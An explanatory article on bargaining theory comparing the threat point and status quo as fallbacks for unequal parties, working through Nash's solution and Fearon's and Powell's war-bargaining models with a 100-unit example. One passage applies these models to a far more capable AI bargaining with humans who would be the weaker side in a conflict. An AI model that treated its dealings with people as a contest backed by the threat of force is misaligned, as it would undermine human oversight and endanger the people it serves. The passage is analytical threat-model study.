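# Threat point or status quo: what two unequal parties fall back on when bargaining fails

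## Bargaining and the two kinds of fallback outcome

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) that deals with parties who could all gain from a deal but prefer different deals. Examples include a buyer and a seller haggling over a house, a union and an employer, and two states disputing a province. Economists and political scientists mostly use the theory to predict who gets what. Their predictions depend on what each party would end up with if the talks failed, even when the talks succeed. That pair of payoffs is called the disagreement point, or fallback.

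The fallback matters most when the parties are very unequal. Suppose a country with a weak army holds a large territory next to a powerful neighbour, and the two negotiate over their border. If they fail to agree, each might keep what it has, or the neighbour might invade. There are serious models of both kinds, and they predict very different treaties.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the fallback with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they are bargaining over a surplus of £20,000. If they are equally impatient to finish, Muthoo expects them to split it evenly and settle at £60,000. Aruna's fallback is keeping a house that is worth £50,000 to her. If it were worth £60,000 to her and Mohan's limit stayed the same, the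 same reasoning would put the price at £65,000.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950) gave the problem its general form in *The Bargaining Problem*. He described each possible deal by two numbers, its worth to each party, and plotted all the deals the parties could reach as a set of points on a plane. The numbers are utilities that also rank gambles, so a coin toss between two deals counts as a deal too, and lies halfway between them on the plot. Nash assigned zero for both parties to the point where they do not cooperate, so every other number measures a gain over no cooperation.

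He laid down three conditions for a solution. The parties should not settle on a deal if another one is better for both. If the set of deals looks the same from either side, their gains should be equal. And if some deals that the parties would have passed over anyway become unavailable, the outcome should stay where it was. Given that each party's utility can be in any units, these conditions leave exactly one solution, the feasible deal that maximises

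$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two parties' utilities from the deal and $(d_1, d_2)$ is the disagreement point.

To prove this, we can choose units so that the deal with the largest product sits at (1, 1), with the disagreement point at zero. No feasible deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, every point on the straight line from it to (1, 1) would also be feasible, and some of those points would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only deal with equal gains and no waste, so the parties choose it. Returning to the actual set removes only deals they would not have chosen, so they still choose (1, 1).

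With money the rule is easy to apply. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of 10 euros. If they cannot agree they go to law, the dispute eats 7 euros, and one sibling comes away with 2 euros and the other with 1. Let $x$ be the share of the sibling with the better lawyer. Nash's rule picks the $x$ that maximises $(x-2)(9-x)$, which is 5.5, halfway between 2 and 9. The other sibling gets 4.5. Each of them, in other words, takes their fallback plus half of the 7 euros that a lawsuit would have wasted. (Esteban and Sákovics think this too kind to the weaker sibling. The better lawyer would count again in any quarrel over those 7 euros, and their own solution gives about 6.67 and 3.33.)

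For any sum $M$ that both parties value euro for euro, Nash's rule gives the first party

$$x_1 = d_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(M - d_1 - d_2).$$

A party's settlement rises by 50 cents for each euro added to its own fallback or removed from the other party's. This is why a threat to reduce the other party's fallback can increase a party's settlement even if nobody carries it out.

It is not entirely clear whether the rule is a prediction or advice. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, observes that Nash left the point open, and Nash did write of "fair bargains". Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, treat it as a prediction and set aside the question of what agreement would be just. The difference matters a great deal for a weak party, because the likely result of a fight may predict what it will get but be a poor guide to what it ought to get.

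### Threat point and status quo point

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. In his barter example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, measured from what each owned at the start. Neither can take the other's belongings by force. If one of them could, "no cooperation" might mean that both keep what they own, or it might mean that they fight over all of it.

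A status quo point is a disagreement point at which each side keeps what it has now. A threat point is one at which each side gets what it can expect if they fight or carry out their threats. In 1950 Nash assumed that neither side could touch the other's property, so the two points roughly coincide. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

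The literature uses "status quo" and "threat point" loosely. Binmore and colleagues mostly call the same quantity the "status quo", but in one place they call it the "threat point". Esteban and Sákovics use "threat point" to mean the result of some wasteful struggle. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) is unusual in treating the two as separate things that each influence the final division. It also drops Nash's condition of equal gains in symmetric cases. With these changes, its approach yields a whole class of solutions instead of Nash's single one.

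Nash's theory has no rule for choosing between the two points. The disagreement outcome is, in Crawford's phrase, "exogenously given", so whoever applies the theory has to supply it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds that nothing in bargaining theory ties the disagreement point to what a party had before the two sides met.

Some guidance does come from asking how talks fail. Binmore and colleagues study a procedure in which two parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small probability $p$ that the talks collapse for good and leave the parties with payoffs $b_1$ and $b_2$. In equilibrium each party offers the other exactly what refusing would be worth. Write $u$ for the pair of payoffs when party 1 makes the offer and $v$ for the pair when party 2 does. Then

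$$v_1 - b_1 = (1-p)(u_1 - b_1), \qquad u_2 - b_2 = (1-p)(v_2 - b_2).$$

It follows that $u$ and $v$ have the same Nash product, measured from $b$. As $p$ shrinks, the two pairs converge, and because their products are equal, they can only converge to the deal with the largest product. Ordinary haggling therefore leads to Nash's solution, with $b$, the outcome that each refusal risks, as the disagreement point.

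When talks fail, the parties might keep refusing forever, or one of them might leave for an option elsewhere. Binmore and colleagues put the disagreement point where the parties would be if both kept refusing. If the risk of collapse pushes them to agree, the disagreement point is what each would get after a collapse. If the cost of delay pushes them, it is what each would get in an endless impasse, which in a wage dispute means whatever the two sides live on during the strike. An option to walk out has no effect unless it beats what the party would get by staying. In Muthoo's house sale, Mohan would pay Aruna £60,000 if she had no rival offer. A rival offer of £59,000 doesn't change the price, because Mohan knows she wouldn't leave to take it. A rival offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000.

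A fight could play any of these roles. If unsettled disputes tend to slide into violence, through accident or lost patience, then each refusal risks a fight, and the threat point is the natural fallback. If both sides keep what they hold until one decides to attack, then war is much more like walking out of the negotiation. The status quo point is then the natural fallback, and the prospect of war only limits how poor a deal the strong side will accept. We cannot tell which description fits a given dispute from how strong each side is.

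The choice of fallback also changes the predictions of economic models of marriage. Some of these models take divorce as the disagreement point. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, instead use an uncooperative marriage in which husband and wife keep to traditional roles. In their model, paying cash to the mother rather than the father can change the division within an existing marriage.

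### An example with 100 units

A numerical example shows how far apart the two fallbacks can be. It uses elements of *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996), which models two sides that already hold shares of something valuable and can each try to impose a settlement by force. In the example, the two sides divide 100 units, each side cares only about how many units it ends up with, and both know all the numbers.

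| | Strong side | Weak side |
|---|---|---|
| Holds now | 60 | 40 |
| Chance of winning everything in a fight | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cost of fighting, whoever wins | 2 | 10 |

Powell measures power by the probability of winning and counts the costs of using force separately. A power asymmetry, in the plainest sense, is a large gap between the two sides' probabilities of winning. In the example, the odds are 19 to 1, and the weak side's costs of fighting are also five times the strong side's. The case is difficult because the strong side holds only 60 of the 100 units and could very probably take the rest. If it already held 95, its holdings would roughly match its strength, and the choice of fallback would matter much less.

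At the status quo point, the strong side holds 60 units and the weak side 40. Those holdings add up to the full 100, so any change from there helps one side at the other's expense. A fight would destroy 12 units in total, so if the parties bargain from that outcome instead, they can share the 12 units saved by not fighting. Models that start from either point, or from a mixture of the two, give the weak side anywhere from 0 to 40 units.

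The line between the 60 and the 40 is a boundary, meaning an existing line between what belongs to one party and what belongs to another, such as a national border, a property line or the surface of a body. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses the word somewhat more broadly, for whatever physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, including cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and state borders. He proposes that such boundaries should help to determine the disagreement point. In the example, any settlement other than 60 and 40 moves the boundary. Real boundaries also determine which things each party has, not just how much, so a people could come out of a settlement with as much land as before and still have lost the land they lived on.

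The same question arises for a dominant AI, meaning one far more capable than the humans it deals with. Humans now hold the land, the property and their own bodies, but they might be much the weaker side in a conflict. Mohseni treats the relationship as a bargain, assuming that AI systems act as if they pursue goals and that these goals can differ from human ones. Outcomes are compared with the no-interaction baseline, which is what a party would have if the other did not exist. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which can be lower. So humans could be right to accept a peaceful agreement, given the alternative, and still be worse off than if they had never built the AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a bargaining model of war to the same two parties and doubts that they would reach an agreement at all. AI capabilities are hard to measure,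 so the two sides could easily misjudge each other. Goldstein also expects commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

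## Models in which the fallback is a fight

Political scientists who treat a fight as the fallback often start from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which asks why wars happen at all. Wars kill people and destroy property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war produces. To make this precise, Fearon needed a measure of what a war is worth to each side before it starts, and the same measure gives a threat point.

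### War as a costly lottery

Fearon treats war as a lottery in which both sides lose something whoever wins. Suppose two sides are dividing territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, the strong side wins all of it with probability $p$, and otherwise the weak side does. Fighting reduces the strong side's payoff by $a$ and the weak side's by $b$. The expected payoff from war is therefore $p - a$ for the strong side and $1 - p - b$ for the weak side.

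Let $x$ be the strong side's share in a peaceful settlement. The strong side prefers the settlement to war if $x > p - a$. The weak side gets $1 - x$ and prefers that to war if $1 - x > 1 - p - b$, which is the same as $x < p + b$. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

$$p - a < x < p + b.$$

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is $a + b$, the amount a war would waste, so if war wastes anything, some peaceful deal is better for both sides. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on a split of 100 dollars, or pay 20 dollars each to fight for all of it with even chances. The fight is worth 30 dollars on average to each of them, so both do better with any split from 31–69 to 69–31.

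The result depends on three assumptions. First, both sides have to accept that there is one true probability of victory. If each person in the example felt certain of winning, each would value the fight at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 dollars could satisfy them both. Second, neither side can be so fond of gambling that it prefers an even chance of everything to a sure half. If the sides dislike risk, the range gets wider. Third, the territory has to be divisible, or the sides need some other way to compensate each other. Fearon doubts that this last condition often fails by itself, since the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

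The costs $a$ and $b$ are relative to the value of the prize, so a state that has little to gain from winning counts as having a high cost of war, even if it would lose few soldiers. A weak side is therefore much safer if it holds something that its strong neighbour barely wants.

### Where the settlement falls

The bargaining range tells us which deals both sides would accept, but not which deal they will reach. One way to choose is to apply Nash's rule with the fight as the disagreement point. The strong side then gets its war payoff plus half of the saved costs:

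$$x = (p - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - a).$$

So each side gets its chance of winning, adjusted by half the difference in costs in favor of the side that would suffer less from a war. The two sides split the savings equally because Nash assumed they were equally skilled at bargaining. If instead one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep all of the savings. The strong side would get $p + b$ if it made the offer, and $p - a$ if the weak side did.

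In the example with 100 units, the strong side can expect 95 − 2 = 93 units from a war, and the weak side 5 − 10 = −5. The range for the strong side's share would run from 93 to 105, but it stops at 100 because there are only 100 units to share.

If the strong side makes the only offer, it can demand everything, because the weak side would lose 5 units by fighting and so accepts 0. Under Nash's rule the strong side gets 95 + 4 = 99 units and the weak side gets 1. If the weak side makes the only offer, it hands over 93 units and keeps 7, which is still less than a fifth of the 40 units it holds at the start.

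The initial 60–40 split does not affect these results, because refusing a deal in these models means going to war. In Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it game, a state that faces a demand can accept it or fight, but it cannot refuse and carry on as before. The weak side would therefore still end up with 0, 1 or 7 units if it had started with 70, or with 2. If it started with 2 and made the only offer, it would gain 5 units from its much stronger neighbour.

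The most the weak side can get is $(1 - p) + a$, its own chance of winning plus the strong side's cost of fighting, or 5 + 2 = 7 units in the example. As $p$ approaches 1 and $a$ approaches 0, this maximum falls to zero, and it no longer matters who makes the offer. If the strong side had a 99 per cent chance of victory and a cost of half a unit, the weak side could get at most 1.5 units. Under Nash's rule the weak side's share reaches zero sooner, because its own high cost of war lowers it. If the strong side's chance of winning rises from 95 to 96 per cent with costs unchanged, the weak side's share falls from 1 to 0.

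### When the strong side has to guess

This assumes that both sides know all the numbers. Fearon also considered a strong side that doesn't know how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose the strong side in the example thinks that the weak side's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units. It could safely demand 95 units, because the weak side would get 5 by accepting and could not expect more than 5 from a war. If it demands all 100, the weak side will fight whenever its cost is below 5, which happens one time in four. The strong side then gets 100 three times out of four and an average of 93 from war the rest of the time. Its overall average is 98.25, more than any smaller demand would bring, so it demands everything and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

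Talking does not remove the risk of war, because every weak side, however much it dreads fighting, gains if the strong side believes it is ready to fight. Fearon shows that in this game the strong side therefore makes the same demand whatever it hears. A lower cost of war also makes the strong side bolder, and once that cost is small enough, there is always some risk of war. This may also explain why small states or groups sometimes choose a war they will almost certainly lose. Fearon mentions Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia, where the weaker party might have wanted a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

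It is less clear whether this explains many real wars. Leaders in a crisis very often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which they took an opponent's firmness as evidence that their own side was less likely to win.

### Choosing the threat

In the models so far, the fight is the fallback by assumption. In his 1953 theory, Nash let the two parties choose their own fallback. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman 2017) describes this game in two stages. In the competitive stage, each party declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and these two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the cooperative stage, the parties agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point by Nash's rule. Each party therefore picks its threat for its effect on the final deal.

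Nash reached his solution in two ways, by modelling the negotiation as a game and by writing down axioms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a paper on cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, sets out the axioms that deal with threats. One is that a player can never gain by losing some of its strategies. Another is that, for each player, there is some way to restrict both players to a single strategy each without making the game better for that player. In effect, these axioms let us replace all the players' possible threats with one pair of threats.

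If the parties can pay each other in money, the game becomes much simpler. Nash's rule for a sum of money $M$, with the threat payoffs as $d_1$ and $d_2$, can be rewritten as

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + d_1 - d_2).$$

Since $M$ is fixed, each party's share depends only on the gap between the two threat payoffs. The first party wants the gap as large as possible and the second wants it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. Kohlberg and Neyman credit this simplification to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

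One example is a game in which two players can earn at most 3 between them. Neither player can guarantee itself more than 0 alone, but player one has a move that leaves it 1 ahead of player two, whatever player two does. The gap between their payoffs is therefore 1, so player one gets 2 and player two gets 1, rather than 1.5 each.

In the example with 100 units, suppose that each side can threaten either to attack or to keep what it has. If neither attacks, the strong side has 60 units and the weak side 40, a gap of 20. If either attacks, the payoffs are 93 and −5, a gap of 98. The wider gap favors the strong side, so it threatens to attack. It receives half of (100 + 98), or 99 units, in the settlement. This is the same as before, although this time it could have chosen the status quo as its fallback.

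In this simple version, the existing line never matters, however favourable it is to the strong side. If the strong side already held all 100 units, the gap between the two sides would be 100 without a war and 98 with one. The weak side would then threaten war, because although it would lose 5 units by fighting, it would gain 1 unit in the settlement by making the threat. Whenever either side can start a fight alone, one of them has a reason to make the fight the threat point, unless the current holdings already match the settlement that the fight would produce.

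Treutlein objects that this kind of bargaining assumes players can commit to threats they wouldn't want to carry out. This is a problem for many threats, but not for the strong side's threat in the original example. The strong side has 60 units now and would get 93 by attacking, so it would want to attack if the talks failed. The objection mainly affects the weak side. If the weak side could promise to destroy 30 units of the strong side's winnings by giving up another 10 units of its own, the threat payoffs would become 63 and −15, and its settlement would rise from 1 unit to 11. But once a war had begun, it would have no reason to give up those 10 units. The strong side would believe the threat only if something bound the weak side to carry it out, such as explosives already in place.

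A party can also come out of threat bargaining worse off than if the two had never bargained. In an example of Treutlein's, two players get 3 each when each does what is best for itself given what the other does, and they would get 4 each if they bargained from there. But the second player can threaten an action that would cut its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. With that threat as the fallback, Nash's rule gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

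Threats can be valuable to parties who look unimportant. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to many players and consider a regulator whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. The regulator's position is worth about a quarter of the total output. If the regulator expects a penalty equal to half of the lost output for refusing without a good reason, that value drops to about a sixteenth. A weak party does best when it can do a lot of damage and lose little by doing it. A side that has little chance in a fight and would lose a lot by fighting has neither advantage.

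### When land is also a source of strength

In the models above, the odds of winning stay the same after the settlement. But territory often provides soldiers, taxes and good defensive positions, so a side that gives up land also becomes weaker. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies what happens when the things each side holds now determine its odds of winning later.

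The two sides bargain in rounds. In each round $t$, the proposer (here the strong side) proposes a new division that gives it a share $x_t$ of the territory, and the weak side accepts or goes to war. If the weak side accepts, each side enjoys its share for that round and they move on to the next. If it fights, the strong side wins everything for good with probability $p(x_{t-1})$, which depends on the previous division because the strong side has not yet had time to make military use of its new land. War also reduces the weak side's payoff once, by $c$. A payoff one round later is worth $\delta$ times as much, where the discount factor $\delta$ is below 1.

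The strong side demands as much as it can without provoking a war. Its best demand therefore leaves the weak side exactly indifferent between fighting now and accepting. If both sides care only about how much territory they have, the condition is

$$\frac{1 - p(x_{t-1})}{1 - \delta} - c \;=\; (1 - x_t) + \delta\left[\frac{1 - p(x_t)}{1 - \delta} - c\right].$$

The left-hand side is the weak side's payoff from fighting now, which is its chance of winning times the value of holding everything forever, $1/(1-\delta)$, minus the cost of war. The right-hand side is its payoff from accepting, which is its share this round plus the discounted value of facing the same choice next round, when its odds of winning depend on the new division.

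Fearon proved that this game has only one equilibrium and that the sides never fight in it, provided the odds change smoothly as territory changes hands. One side gives up its land in a series of small concessions, known as "salami tactics", none of which is worth a war.

#### If odds equal holdings

The simplest case is the one in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, so that $p(x) = x$. The condition becomes

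$$\frac{1 - x_{t-1}}{1 - \delta} - c = \frac{1 - x_t}{1 - \delta} - \delta c,$$

and solving it for the new demand gives

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + c(1 - \delta)^2.$$

The strong side takes a slice of the same size every round. Suppose that $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$. Holding the whole territory forever is then worth 10, so a war costs the weak side a tenth of that, as in the example with 100 units. Each slice is 0.01 of the territory, or one unit out of 100. A side that starts with 60 units and makes the demands therefore takes the other 40 in 40 rounds.

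The end could come even sooner. After 30 rounds the weak side has 10 units left. A war would give it a 10 per cent chance of winning everything, but that chance is worth no more than the war would cost, so it has nothing to gain by refusing a demand for the remaining 10 units. Fearon describes a state in this position as preferring to "go out of business" quietly rather than face the punishment of a war.

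The weak side loses everything without a fight, even though it starts this process with a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. A war would be worth only 30 units to it, about the same as the income from its shrinking territory. It is right to accept at each step, given that it cannot stop the next demand. It gets the value of that income early, while it still has most of its land, and so it ends up with nothing.

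The result depends as much on who makes the demands as on who is stronger. In this version, a side that began with only 10 units could also take everything, one unit at a time, if it made the demands. Its neighbour would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war at the two sides' starting strengths, but would never find a single unit worth fighting over.

#### Offence and defence dominance

It is quite special for odds to match holdings exactly. Fearon also considered odds that are more or less sensitive to territory, using

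$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + m\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

with $p$ kept between 0 and 1. Two sides with equal territory have equal chances, and the slope $m$ measures how much an extra unit of land improves a side's odds. If $m$ is below 1, extra land helps only a little, and a small state can defend itself fairly well. This is defence dominance. If $m$ is above 1, a small advantage in land produces a large advantage in war, and the situation is one of offence dominance. There is one division at which the demands stop changing:

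$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c(1 - \delta)}{1 - m}.$$

Under defence dominance, the border moves towards this division from almost any starting point. With $m = 0.5$ and the same costs and discount factor as before, $x^*$ is 0.7. A proposer that starts with 60 units will gradually expand to 70 and stop. One that starts with 90 must give land back until it has 70, because its neighbour is strong enough, relative to the little it holds, to prefer war to its current share. As a side gives up land under defence dominance, its power falls more slowly than its holdings, so it grows more willing to resist.

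Under offence dominance, $x^*$ becomes a tipping point. With $m = 2$ it lies at 0.4, or 40 units. A proposer with 60 units is above it, and each gain makes the next one easier, so the weak side loses everything in about nine rounds. A proposer that started below it would have to keep making concessions until it had almost nothing left.

Under defence dominance, the original division therefore doesn't affect where the border ends up. Under offence dominance, it decides which side survives, but the border still disappears. Neither side keeps its land just because it held it at the start.

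Much of this holds even without take-it-or-leave-it demands. Fearon allowed any bargaining procedure in which each side can always choose to fight, and looked at peaceful paths where the border moves in only one direction. These paths all lead to a roughly equal division if defence dominance is strong enough and the starting division isn't too extreme. They all lead to the elimination or near-elimination of the less favoured side if offence dominance is strong enough and the starting division is unequal enough.

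Salami tactics require a weak side that can still put up a fight. In the original example with 100 units, the weak side would already lose by fighting in the first round, so the strong side can demand everything at once.

Fearon notes that the old line can survive in this model if land can change hands only in large pieces, because patient states may then prefer to fight rather than give up even the smallest piece. The same preference can also lead to war, if the side that wants more land would rather fight than go without it.

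### Large and rapid shifts in power

With complete information, the models discussed so far always end in peace, because a side that could lose a war will make whatever concession is needed to prevent one. In 2006 Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these models fit some history badly. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As it became surer, it decided that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. If missing information had been the only cause of war, learning more should have made war less likely.

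The alternative explanation is a commitment problem. Fearon had already described several kinds in his 1995 article. In one, a declining state attacks a rising one. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is weak and would promise to be moderate later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon suggests that this worry made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, as they saw Russian military power growing, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

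Strategic land can cause the same problem. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not think the islands were worth a war, but they did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the islands would have helped him press for more. In his 1996 model, Fearon shows that bargaining can break down when a small transfer causes a jump in one side's odds of winning a war, for instance by putting that side across a river or mountain range.

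First-strike advantages create a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can safely rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

Powell showed that one condition covers all of these cases. Let $B$ be the value of everything the two sides can share from now on, when the total available in each round is 1. Let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what each side could secure by fighting at time $t$, and suppose that side 1 is about to become stronger. To keep the peace, side 1 must offer side 2 at least $M_2(t)$. It can hand over everything this round, which is worth 1. It can also promise future transfers, but side 2 knows that from the next round on, side 1 will never settle for less than $M_1(t+1)$. The most that side 1 can credibly offer is therefore $1 + \delta[B - M_1(t+1)]$.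 If this is less than $M_2(t)$, side 2 attacks now. Since $B = 1 + \delta B$, the condition for war can be written as

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

War follows when side 1's power increases in a single round by more than the surplus the two sides would share by not fighting. Speed matters because a slow shift of the same overall size can be spread over many rounds, with each round's shift small enough for side 1 to make up for.

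If war destroys a fraction $d$ of the territory's value and both sides are very patient, a declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than $d/(1-d)$. Powell finds the same threshold for a first-strike advantage and for a jump in the chance of winning caused by strategic land. This corrects Fearon's 1996 result, in which a jump of any size could cause a war between patient states. Fearon's model made the cost of war a fixed sum, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of future benefits. If war instead destroys a share of those benefits, small jumps do not cause war.

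In the example with 100 units, a war would waste 12 units, so $d$ is 0.12 and the threshold is about 14 percentage points. The weak side has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, so its chance cannot fall by more than 5 points, and it has no reason to start a preventive war. The danger comes earlier. If the two sides were evenly matched and one knew that its chance of winning would drop from 50 to 5 per cent in the next round, the 45-point fall would exceed the threshold, and that side would do better to attack at once. Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement to this war, but the rising side could not be trusted to keep one.

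Powell also points out that a strong side may attack for a reason unrelated to shifting odds. Most of these models treat weapons as free, but a state that has to spend heavily every year to deter a rival may prefer one war that eliminates both the rival and the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The money saved on deterrence is then part of what the strong side could win by fighting, which makes the threat point worse for the weak side.

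A rising side can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving up some of its new strength before it can use that strength. Fearon interprets an old European practice this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. This works only if the sources of power can change hands reliably, as provinces could in the eighteenth century.

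## Models in which the fallback is what each side already holds

When one government rejects another's proposal for a new border, the old border usually stays in place and the talks go on. One family of models starts from this situation, unlike the war models, in which a refusal starts a war. Each side benefits from its present holdings for as long as the two disagree, so those holdings are the fallback.

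### Haggling while each side keeps what it has

Muthoo distinguishes a party's inside option, what it gets while the talks continue, from its outside option, what it gets by ending them. Aruna's inside option is the use of her house until she and Mohan agree on a price. In a border dispute, each side's inside option is the income from the land it holds now.

The standard model of such talks comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. The sides take turns making offers, as in the procedure with a risk of collapse, but here the talks can go on forever and a refusal leads only to a round's delay.

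In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell gives each side an income during the talks. Suppose the strong side holds $q$, the weak side holds $w$, and a deal would make a total of $T$ available in every round, where $T$ is at least $q + w$. The discount factor is again $\delta$. When the strong side proposes, it demands $s$ for itself. When the weak side proposes, it offers the strong side $r$. Each proposer asks for as much as the other side will accept, so if both sides value units one for one,

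$$T - s = (1-\delta)w + \delta(T - r), \qquad r = (1-\delta)q + \delta s.$$

The first equation makes the weak side indifferent between accepting now and living on its holdings for one more round before getting its own proposal. The second does the same for the strong side. If $G = T - q - w$ is the joint gain from a deal, the solution is

$$s = q + \frac{G}{1+\delta}, \qquad r = q + \frac{\delta G}{1+\delta}.$$

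Each side gets its holdings plus a share of the gain, and the proposer's share is slightly larger. As the sides become more patient, $\delta$ approaches 1 and the shares become equal. The limiting division is Nash's rule with current holdings as the disagreement point, in line with the general result of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*.

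If opening the border to trade added 10 units in every round to the example with 100 units, patient sides would settle at 65 and 45. With $\delta = 0.9$, the strong side would get 65.3 if it made the first proposal and 64.7 if the weak side did.

Without a joint gain, $G$ is zero and both formulas give $q$. The strong side can keep proposing a new border, but the weak side loses nothing by refusing, so the line stays at 60 and 40. The odds of winning a war don't appear in the formula.

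Differences in patience affect only how the two sides split the gain. When the rounds are short, the split depends on how fast each side discounts the future. According to Binmore and colleagues, a weak side that discounts four times as fast gets a fifth of the gain, which here means a settlement of 68 and 42. Muthoo expects patience to matter in this way in trade talks between rich and poor countries. Both gain from an agreement, but the rich country gains more because the poor one is usually in more of a hurry.

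This result requires that neither side can affect the other's holdings during the talks. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the payoffs during disagreement depend on a game between the two sides. In each round, for example, a union might choose whether to strike and an employer whether to lock the workers out. If the sides are patient enough, many settlements become possible, and some come only after a wasteful delay, even though both sides have full information from the start.

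Economists who study wages usually set the disagreement point at what the two sides would get if one of them walked out for good. In *Bargaining with Outside Options*, Binmore and Eguia (2017) argue that this is a mistake, because it suits only a negotiation in which each side makes one final demand. In most negotiations nobody believes a final offer, since the other side can always answer with a counteroffer. The same objection applies to the war models with a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, unless the side making it can force an immediate decision.

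### Adding the option of force

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) also lets the side that receives a proposal attack instead of accepting or refusing. An attack ends the talks in the same lottery as in the war models, with the strong side's chance of winning $p$ and the costs $a$ and $b$. Until someone attacks or accepts, both sides continue to benefit from what they hold. Let the whole territory be worth 1, so that the strong side holds $q$ and the weak side $1 - q$.

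The strong side is dissatisfied if the $p - a$ it expects from a war is more than the $q$ it holds. If there are joint gains, the comparison is instead with the deal the two sides would reach if force were impossible. In the example, the strong side expects 93 units from a war and holds 60, so it is dissatisfied. The weak side expects −5 and holds 40, so it is not. The two sides can never both be dissatisfied, because their holdings add up to 100 units and their war payoffs to only 88.

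If neither side is dissatisfied, no threat of war is believable, and the line stays where it is. If one side is dissatisfied and both know all the costs, the other offers it exactly what it expects to get from fighting, so the weak side offers 93 units and keeps 7.

The threat of attack works much like Aruna's rival buyer, whose offer of £65,000 raised the price to £65,000 and no higher. The strong side can attack instead of bargaining, but once the weak side has offered 93, it has no reason to, so it can't use the threat of war to get a 94th unit. If the strong side refused and asked for 96, the weak side would offer 93 again.

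Nash's rule applied to the threat point gave 99 and 1, because it splits equally the 12 units that the sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model the weak side keeps all 12, so it ends up with 7 units. That is 6 more than under Nash's rule, but 33 fewer than the 40 it started with.

The old line determines whether anything changes, but not where the new line falls. The strong side would end up with 93 units whether it had started with 60 or 30. If it had started with 97, it would be satisfied, and the weak side would keep its 3 units. The status quo and the threat point therefore both matter. Buoncristiani and colleagues assumed this, but here it follows from the order in which the sides can act.

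Force also changes who benefits from a joint gain. Suppose again that a deal would add 10 units, and that the winner of a war would get them too. The strong side now expects 0.95 × 110 − 2 = 102.5 from fighting, so the weak side must offer 102.5 and keeps 7.5. The strong side thus gets 9.5 of the extra 10 units, whereas without force each side would have got 5.

### Who can attack, and when

It is a bit odd that the dissatisfied side gets none of the savings from avoiding a war. Leventoğlu and Tarar's *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* traces this to a rule in Powell's model that a side can attack only in a round in which it has just received a proposal. When the strong side is proposing, the weak side knows that no attack can come until the next round, so the strong side has to settle for less than its war payoff. With $\delta = 0.9$, it would propose 89.7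 units for itself, although it expects 93 from a war.

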